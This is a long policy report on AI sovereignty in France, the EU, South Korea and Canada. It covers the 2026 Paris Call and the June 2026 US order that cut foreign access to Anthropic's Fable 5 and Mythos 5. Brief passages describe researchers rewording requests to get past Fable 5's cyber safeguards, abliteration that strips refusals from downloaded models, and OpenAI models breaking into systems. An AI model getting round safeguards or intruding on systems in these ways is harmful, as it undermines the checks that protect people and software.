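Mistral Large 4 had scored 38 on the previous version of the index. According to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026), that made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though it was behind free Chinese models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Tests whose questions or answers are secret make up 60% of the new version. A dozen models that people can download, or soon will, lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost none. The new tasks may be harder for weaker models, but the drop also suggests that public tests had overstated the abilities of the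 downloadable ones, perhaps because some of the questions were in their training data.

Mistral now sells sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power or data that a customer can keep using and controlling if foreign suppliers withdraw, and no longer presents itself mainly as a rival to OpenAI. A hospital that has downloaded a Mistral model can run it for years, whatever the US government does. The hospital could do the same with a better Chinese model, but Mistral is a supplier that French institutions trust and that can build the next version. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models, a purchase it could hardly have made from a Chinese company. The bet on Mistral has partly succeeded in reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, but it has not brought France level with the leaders in AI.

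### Nuclear power and other people's money

France has one thing that AI companies badly need, which is spare electricity. Nuclear reactors generate about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 the country exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 terawatt-hours

so the 2024 surplus would have supplied about ten of them, with very low carbon emissions. Few data centres anywhere were that large in 2024. EDF, the state electricity company, offered developers land it owned close to existing grid connections. This could matter more than the price of the power, because delays are so expensive.

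On the eve of the February 2025 summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI over the following years, most of it for data centres. He contrasted President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with a French one, "plug, baby, plug". The United Arab Emirates promised between €30 billion and €50 billion of the total, and the Canadian investor Brookfield €20 billion. Bpifrance separately said it would invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029.

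Macron compared the €109 billion with Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on American data centres. The two figures are about equal relative to population. But training a frontier model costs the same in a small country as in a large one, and the French sum buys only about a fifth as much computing power.

The largest project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus south-east of Paris, planned by the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. Its first phase is due in 2028. For now the scale is much smaller. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU. Each of the seven "gigafactories" that the Commission wants to subsidise would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the power of the centres now running.

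Nuclear power makes France a good place for data centres, whoever owns them. The chips come from Nvidia, which needs American permission to export its best ones, and a foreign owner can rent the computing power to whichever company pays most. The data centres bring jobs and tax revenue, but only the computing power that Mistral or the state controls counts as sovereign AI.

### The fight over general-purpose models

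Within six months of Mistral's founding, EU negotiators were arguing about whether the AI Act should place any duties on general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties. Euractiv reported that France, Germany and Italy told the other member states in early November 2023 that they opposed binding duties, and that the Parliament's officials walked out of the meeting.

The three governments then circulated a joint paper. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications, such as a tool that sorts job applicants, but not the models behind them. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's abilities and limits, and would follow codes of conduct. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could introduce them later if companies kept breaking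 the codes.

France also had an economic reason. A company with a few dozen employees would feel the cost of compliance far more than Google would, and Macron feared that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. He said so in a speech just after negotiators reached a deal that December, and noted that British developers would face no such rule.

Critics answered that duties on users alone would fall on the wrong companies. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot see the training data or test for dangers deep inside the model; only the developer can. The argument is strong, and even stronger for misuse, because someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack will not carry out a risk assessment first.

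The critics also accused the government of protecting one company. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become an adviser and shareholder at Mistral and campaigned publicly against the duties. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the law, said Mistral was defending its business, not the public interest. In February 2024, a few weeks after France dropped its opposition, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began selling Mistral's newest model. Several members of the European Parliament felt deceived because they had heard for months that softer rules would help Europe stand up to American companies.

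The Microsoft deal was small and proves little about the government's motives. France's change of position is better evidence. In the first half of 2022, when France chaired the talks among member states, it proposed applying some of the Act's high-risk duties to general-purpose AI. The chair has to look for compromises, so this was not purely a French position. Still, about eighteen months later France was resisting such duties, and the most obvious change in between was the arrival of a promising French developer. ChatGPT had also arrived, but it strengthened the case for regulating these models.

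Protecting a young company is a legitimate aim, and Germany, which had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, acted similarly. France got codes of practice, lighter duties for free and open-source models, and a compute threshold that no Mistral model had then crossed. By outside estimates, Mistral crossed it in July 2024. A year later the company signed the whole Code of Practice, including the safety chapter. Since Mistral could accept the duties that France had fought, it is hard to believe that France had to choose between those duties and the company.

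### The Paris summit of February 2025

The second summit in the series that began at Bletchley was held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised there to publish safety frameworks before the third summit, which France was to host. Each framework would define the level of risk that the company considered intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

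France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. Preparatory groups worked on five themes: AI in the public interest, jobs, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and international governance. An international panel led by Yoshua Bengio had just published a long scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, but the organisers gave it far less prominence than the investments. Several companies, including Mistral, had still not published the frameworks they had promised, and France did not press them to do so.

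There were some good arguments for the shift. Most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America had little say over frontier models and were more interested in getting useful, affordable AI. Governments, companies and charities launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with $400 million. France also brought in countries that had stayed away from Bletchley. About sixty countries, including China, India, Japan and Canada, signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as did the EU.

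The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned Europe against excessive regulation. Britain's objection was almost the opposite, that the declaration contained too little on security and governance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

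The summit had mixed results for France's influence. France gathered more signatures than Britain had at Bletchley, including China's, but it did so with a text that required almost nothing of anyone. The United States, where most of the leading developers work, did not sign. France was also trying to attract investors and announcing €109 billion of data centres, which gave it a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects such as how AI might escape human control.

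### INESIA, the evaluation institute

Ten days before the summit, France created a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, known as INESIA. Two government offices steer it, one responsible for national security and the other for business. Its work falls to four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the public research institute for computing
- LNE, the national testing laboratory that Rignell had praised in 2023
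- PEReN, a group of government data scientists who study online platforms

INESIA is therefore a network whose members lend it staff. The government gave it no legal status of its own and announced no separate budget at the launch. This arrangement has advantages. ANSSI already knows how to handle secrets, LNE has long experience of certifying products, and France could start at once instead of spending a year on recruitment. But the researchers also have other work to do at their four home institutions, and a developer that wants to share an unreleased model may not know whom to contact.

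Britain's institute had about £66 million that year. A French equivalent would have cost less than a thousandth of the €109 billion that Macron announced for data centres. He could not redirect the private investors' money, but Bpifrance's €10 billion alone would have funded such an institute for more than a century. France had the money for both Mistral and serious testing. Skilled people were scarcer, since Mistral was recruiting from the same laboratories. But France could still have staffed a larger institute, as Britain had found enough people even with Google DeepMind nearby.

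### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted a meeting of around fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed that day. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

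The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list and omits Sakana AI without explanation. The text also changed. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification.

The signatories recognise dangers that the 2025 declaration barely mentioned, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control, but their promises are more cautious.

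| Subject | What the signatories promise | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by independent experts | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop a model, even during training or internal use | Applies to operations "within their control" |
| Test results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a shared public repository | No date, and nobody named to run it |
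| Incidents | Governments and companies will share information and early warnings | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law should clarify who answers for large-scale damage | No promise to pass such a law |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer safe, confidential channels | No date |

A developer that currently allows very little outside testing could sign the first promise and change nothing, because it would be held only to its existing practice. The shutdown promise hardly applies to the models that Mistral gives away, because a developer cannot switch off a model once people have downloaded it.

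The text does mention one danger of open models, which is that users can edit a downloaded model to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not say how. France has good reason to want vague wording, because Mistral planned to release Large 4 for download, and Downing notes that the model's best result was on a cyber test.

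The signatories' firmest commitment is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The EU's AI Act already supplies such rules in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but where a country has none, there is nothing to comply with until its government writes some.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety that helped organise a 2025 appeal for international "red lines", objected that the Call is too weak. The objection is fair, since the signatories set no common limit on risk. The Seoul promises of 2024 strengthen the objection, because they had a deadline and required each company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. The Call refers approvingly to those promises but adds no deadline or limit of its own. Its most useful new element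 is probably the plan for comparable, public test results, which would help governments that cannot do their own testing, if somebody builds the repository.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence matters less in Europe, where it has signed the EU's more demanding Code of Practice. Germany and Italy, France's partners in 2023, do not appear on either list. Far fewer governments support the Call than supported the 2025 declaration, but two of the three leading American developers support it.

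### Why France returned to safety

Macron himself gave AI's dangers as the reason. In a post that Stanciuc quotes, he wrote that AI was advancing very fast and that people had already seen the real risks to collective security.

Events support him on the timing. In the four months before the meeting, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company with French founders, and the UN Security Council held a session on AI. The White House had also shut British testers out of a new American model for five weeks. American suppliers had become less dependable, so the French government had reason to worry about both what frontier models could do and who would be allowed to examine them. None of this had happened when Macron welcomed investors to Paris in February 2025.

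Supporting AI safety had also become easier for France. In 2023 the government had believed that binding duties might cripple Mistral, but the company had since accepted the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which were now in force. The Call required less than those duties, so signing it put almost no extra burden on Mistral.

Diplomacy explains much of the initiative's form. In November 2018, during the first Paris Peace Forum, Macron launched a "Paris Call" on trust and security in cyberspace. It too was voluntary and open to companies as well as states, and the United States, China and Russia all declined to sign at first. France knows how to run such an event and gets credit for hosting it. It also chaired the G7 in 2026, and Britain was preparing to take the subject to the G20, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports. Because several countries had already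 signed a French text, France could claim to have shaped whatever followed.

The Call contains nothing that cost France money or that Mistral disliked, either of which would have been evidence of conviction. Macron chose to include loss of control in the text, which a leader interested only in publicity could have left out, but the Bletchley declaration had already included it three years earlier.

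His government's next large initiative aimed to catch up in AI. On 2 December, France and six other EU states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory, according to the Élysée statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives a total of more than €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

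The same evening, Macron's office published a second "Paris call", this one for European technological and industrial leadership. Mistral, Airbus, BMW and other large companies promised to speed up their work on AI, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Macron urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China.

A government can sincerely want both. The November text's stated purpose is to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which is close to Rignell's commercial case for safety. But the Call falls well short of making safety a French speciality. Most likely, alarming events made safety urgent again, and France responded by hosting a meeting, which it could do quickly and cheaply. A proper budget for INESIA would be the simplest sign that France intends to go further.

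## The June 2026 loss of access to American models

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By Friday night no customer could use either, because the US government had ordered the company to keep them from foreigners. Public access returned after nineteen days. The interruption did most users little harm, but it showed how quickly a country can lose AI it buys from abroad. Analysts disagree about what such a country should do.

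### The order and its withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa as well as a bank in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality,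 so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control to target specific AI models.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would point out weaknesses in software despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The government learned of the researchers' report and acted on it.

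Anthropic objected that the discovery was minor. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried could also write the same attack code. The company accepted that a government should be able to block a dangerous release, but wanted a fair legal process based on technical facts. It said that if one narrow gap in the safeguards justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything new.

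Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But it also reported that the Commerce Department's testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, a claim the department could easily have contradicted.

Foreign customers may have lost access to the models because of a dispute that had little to do with them. Afek Shamir, in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026), thinks it plausible that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export law as a convenient tool. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, suggests that the real target was Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company".

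Relations improved after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit in France in mid-June. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let the company release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

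The US attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Users in every country got the filter. The EU relies on the size of its market for this kind of influence over a product, whereas the American government only had to write to a company in its jurisdiction.

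### What foreign users and governments lost

Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously until that weekend.

The immediate damage was limited, partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few companies can have built anything important on it. Customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. According to Shamir's article, GPT-5.5 was also about as capable and remained free of controls, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would do far more harm.

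Cyber defence was the main exception, because the best model matters there. Days before the order, Anthropic was discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission then had to raise the matter with the White House. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so part of the loss lasted months longer than the order.

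Allies got no special treatment. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the situation but said countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

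### One country's precaution and another's supply

The American government presented the order as a precaution. It cut off every other country's access to the models, and foreign governments had no say in whether the danger justified that.

Foreigners might still have gained some safety, since criminals abroad also lost Fable 5. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were insufficient. Shamir answers that defenders need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's tests also count against Salla's view, because the disputed attack code was available from a weaker model that remained on sale. When the government first relaxed the order, it released the less restricted model to American institutions while foreigners were still waiting for the safer one. That makes sense if the aim was to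 protect American networks first, but it did little to protect networks elsewhere.

The episode may also have made precaution less popular abroad. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that treats warnings of catastrophic risk as a strategy by large technology companies to keep the best models for themselves. The order is poor evidence for that theory, since Anthropic opposed the order. But people will trust safety arguments less if they see such arguments used, without published evidence, to take technology away from foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly argues that Washington's volatile approach undercuts global safety and governance.

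A future order could be easier to impose. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so the order hurt American customers too and gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Shamir had predicted an early agreement partly because the order also shut out foreign employees who were crucial to developing Anthropic's models. If developers learn to verify nationality, or if the government exempts their foreign staff, the government will be able to cut off foreigners with much less harm to the United States.

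### Specialise, align, share or hedge

In February, four months before the order, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) proposed four strategies in a Chatham House paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*. They thought complete independence was unattainable and looked for ways to gain more control. A country could specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with the United States or China, share capacity with others, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

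Specialising did not protect countries from losing access in June. Dutch companies make machines that chip factories need, and South Korean companies make memory chips, but both countries were cut off along with everyone else. So was Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A speciality gives a country leverage only if the country can credibly threaten to withhold what it supplies, and no sensible government would risk a major export industry over a three-week interruption. The threat would be more believable if the cut-off looked permanent.

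Aligning with a superpower worked no better. Chatham House had warned that alignment is a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access, and "not a hedge". Britain had aligned itself more fully than most countries, but it regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. The paper recommends "informed dependence", which includes putting the terms of the relationship in writing and monitoring the risks. A written promise of advance notice would have been useful in June, although a government can usually get out of such a promise by invoking national security.

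Negotiating together helped the EU's members a little, since the Commission could speak to the White House for all 27. It is hard to tell whether the talks sped up the settlement, because American customers and Anthropic wanted one too. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argued in July that middle powers should form small partnerships around complementary strengths. Such a group could have kept working in June if it already had a good model of its own, but sharing a model costs much more than negotiating together.

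Hedging would have worked best, because a company that had prepared a second supplier could have moved its work within hours, though some substitutes are safer from American decisions than others.

| Option for a European company | Available during the order? | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No | Anthropic or the US government |
| Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model | Yes | Anthropic or the US government |
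| GPT-5.5 | Yes | OpenAI or the US government |
| GPT-5.6, released in late June | Only to vetted partners | OpenAI or the US government |
| A Chinese or French model already running on the company's own computers | Yes | Nobody from a distance |

Using several American suppliers may not protect a state from losing access. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so two rival suppliers were restricting their newest models at the same time and for much the same reason. Downloaded models avoid that problem, but the best ones are mostly Chinese, and some public bodies will not accept those for sensitive work.

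A company can hedge against losing access to a model without much difficulty. It has to test its software with a second model, keep its data in a form that both can use, and accept somewhat worse results after a switch. Many companies still don't do this. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of respondents said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they chose where to run AI. Governments could at least require hospitals, power companies and their own departments to have a tested substitute.

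### Adopting AI without building it

Leicht and Ball's advice to compete at adapting the best models instead of building them also dates from February. It seems worse now, because the countries that use American models most would lose the most if they were cut off.

But the June interruption alone does not show that the strategy is wrong. It lasted nineteen days, about 5% of a year, and for most of that time companies could use a slightly older model. A country that spent the year avoiding American AI for fear of such an interruption would probably have lost more than it gained. Skill at using AI should also make it easier to switch suppliers, provided that companies' software does not depend on one of them. The strategy is weak against a long cut-off from all the leading American models, because it offers no substitute of comparable quality.

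Leicht offered another plan on 19 June, a week after the order, in the conversation that Reed summarises. He doubted that allied states would build a frontier model together, so he suggested that countries work out what will remain scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and build their economic strength on that. Even then, according to Reed's summary, the United States would have more leverage and an incentive to bring the scarce industries home.

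### Building capacity together

Others concluded that Europe had to build its own models. The French AI and Digital Council wrote that it would be risky to leave model development to others and concentrate on applications. The German researcher Gitta Kutyniok called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Matthias Hein, another German researcher, wanted several European suppliers, because nobody can count on commercial companies to keep giving their models away.

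A European frontier model would have protected its users completely in June, but it would be very expensive insurance. Leicht's estimate for an allied project comes to about $125 billion a year. Suppose that its only benefit was to cover one nineteen-day interruption every year. To justify the expense, each day without American models would have to cost the members at least

$125 billion ÷ 19 ≈ $6.6 billion

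which is more than a tenth of the EU's daily economic output. Nothing close to that happened in June. If the interruption lasted the whole year, a loss of about $0.34 billion a day would be enough. The case for building therefore depends mostly on how likely a long cut-off is, and on whatever else the model would earn or make possible.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published in September, cites the June order as one of its examples and proposes a narrower arrangement called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs, computing power and data, and each would keep control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for machines and industry, especially in hospitals, electricity grids, railways and other regulated fields where buyers care who controls a system and which country's law applies. They would keep using American models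 for much of their other work.

Brookings wants governments to create the demand by making binding purchases, open to suppliers from all the member countries. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories, and governments have already budgeted for it. Firm orders also let a supplier borrow against future income, as launch orders did for Airbus. The risk without them is a project like Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no product of its own.

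This plan would not have helped in June 2026. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings suggests starting with, expects its first large model around 2028, when the first gigafactories should also open. From then on, a railway running a pooled model could keep using it despite an order like the one in June.

Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still stop it from expanding. But chips already installed normally keep working when new exports stop, whereas a model supplied over the internet can be cut off the same evening. Spare chips and downloaded models would give a country more time, and Brookings recommends both.

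The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings concedes that existing European programmes can provide only tens of billions. It may be no cheaper than Leicht's frontier project, though the money would buy factories, energy systems and other things useful beyond AI models. The United States might also retaliate. In a draft letter that Reuters reported in August, the State Department wrote that governments could not belong to both Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group, and "duplicative" initiatives with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent alliance of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

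### Asking for guarantees

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told journalists after the order that Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5. He wanted contracts that guarantee access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, makes a similar case on a larger scale. It mentions earlier worries about access to Mythos but not the June order, so it probably predates the order.

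Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fears that the United States could then dominate everyone else. It advises middle powers not to build frontier models but to support American foreign policy, host data centres and invest in the leading companies, in return for guaranteed access to American models on the same commercial terms as American firms. It says they should also be ready to turn to China and sell it chips and chip-making equipment, to make the United States keep its promise.

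Some of this leverage would have put pressure on the wrong party. AI companies badly need computing power. Anthropic agreed in May to pay a rival, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent it, so an offer of European data centres should interest Anthropic. But Anthropic already wanted to serve Europe in June, and the American government stopped it. Some of that government's leaders disliked Anthropic, so a threat to its income would not have moved them much.

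Hosting the models abroad would not have preserved access, because the order applied to people's nationality. A French customer would have lost Fable 5 even if it ran on a computer in France. The French AI and Digital Council accepts that hosting could give France bargaining power but says it would not prevent a cut-off. Only a host that had its own copy of the model and was willing to defy American law could have kept it running, and developers are unlikely to hand over their most valuable asset on those terms.

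A threat to supply China would have put direct pressure on the American government, but it would also have risked military alliances and a large trade relationship to recover a model that returned in under three weeks. The threat would be more credible in response to a lasting exclusion from much stronger AI, though carrying it out would strengthen China's AI and could speed up a dangerous race. Forethought also suggests that the allies obtain a means of disabling American data centres if the United States breaks its promise, but it is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to that.

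As a final safeguard, Forethought proposes that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. It admits that a binding design might permanently hand military and political power to AI, which Americans could find insane. It also warns that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait. For now, more ordinary guarantees, such as advance notice and equal treatment for allies, seem worth asking for because they require little sacrifice. A government that gets them should still keep a second model ready.

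## South Korea and Canada: building domestic AI with and without a general law

South Korea and Canada are both funding domestic AI, partly so that a foreign supplier or government cannot cut off their access to the technology. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, while Canada worked on one for two and a half years and then let it lapse.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president. On 6 January 2025, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced his resignation and ended the session of Parliament, which cancelled all unfinished government bills, including its AI bill. Both countries were in political turmoil, so the contents of the two bills better explain why only South Korea's passed.

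### The Seoul summit

South Korea's first large step in AI governance was to host the second AI safety summit with Britain in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including South Korea's Naver and Samsung, Canada's Cohere and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. South Korea opened its own AI safety institute that November. At very little cost, the summit brought South Korea into the group of countries that shape AI norms, though the companies' promises were voluntary.

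### What the AI Basic Act requires

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, calls South Korea the first country to put its AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single statute. Industrial policy takes up most of the statute. Only six of the 43 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) cover companies' duties. Others promise support for data centres, start-ups, training data and expansion abroad. A member of parliament who cared little about AI safety therefore still had good reasons to vote for the law.

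South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the date at the top of CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The enforcement decree, which supplies the details, took effect the same day, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. An article on the Chinese portal Sina, *韩国实施全球首部《AI基本法》* (2026), dates the Act to 22 July instead, probably because of an amendment. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 21 July. The amendment directed public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and added support for people who have trouble using AI.

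#### High-impact uses

The Act names ten areas in which AI can be "high-impact", among them energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, police use of biometric data, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. Before launching a product, a company has to check whether it falls into this class, and can ask the science ministry if unsure. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the operator of a high-impact system must then:

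- be able to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and, in summary, the training data
- have a plan for protecting users
- let people supervise the system and step in
- keep records of what it did to make the system safe

It must also tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and should try to assess the effects on their fundamental rights.

A system is not high-impact just because it is used in a listed area. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains that under the ministry's guidelines, classification also depends on how serious the effects are and how far people really take part in the decision. Software that corrects spelling in job applications would not count. Software that ranks the applicants might, even if a manager signs off on the result, because a manager who always accepts the ranking is not really taking part in the decision.

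When the law began, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government defined the class more narrowly, as fully automated systems. Officials thought no service in South Korea yet qualified, though driverless cars might later. On that view, a bank whose staff approve an AI's loan scores has almost no duties to its customers under this part of the Act, though it could have all the listed duties on Lee's reading of the guidelines.

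The Act's wording leaves another gap because it covers companies that "provide" AI or products that use it. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, points out that a bank that builds its own loan-scoring model provides customers with loans, not AI. The bank could argue that the Act does not apply and never tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Applicants who do not know this can hardly challenge a decision on that ground. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, reports that Kang wants the government to rule out this reading.

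#### The compute threshold

Separate duties apply to the most powerful systems, whatever people use them for. Under the decree, these are systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and could have wide and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. A system has to meet all three conditions, according to Kim Dong-won's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). Its operator must then find, assess and reduce risks during development and use, monitor and respond to incidents, and report the results to the science minister.

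In January 2026 the ministry believed that no model in the world met these conditions. Computation alone cannot have been the reason. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold is also well within the leading developers' reach. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. With all the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, reaching the threshold would take

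10²⁶ ÷ (1.74 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 144,000 seconds

or about 40 hours. OpenAI needs many of those chips to serve its customers, but a tenth of them could do it in 17 days.

The ministry must therefore have relied on the other two conditions, or on developers seldom publishing how much computation they use in training. Its January statement also looks out of date, because GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the British institute's hardest test network in every completed run, seems likely to meet all three conditions. If the ministry still finds that no model qualifies, this part of the Act protects nobody.

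The EU's duties for frontier models had applied since August 2025 when South Korean officials called their own a world first. The EU's duties also start at a lower threshold, a tenth of the training computation set in South Korea.

#### Penalties and the grace period

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $21,000. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a local agent, and disobeying an order from the ministry. If a company breaks the safety duties for its most powerful model, the ministry first orders it to correct or suspend what it is doing, and the company risks the fine only if it disobeys.

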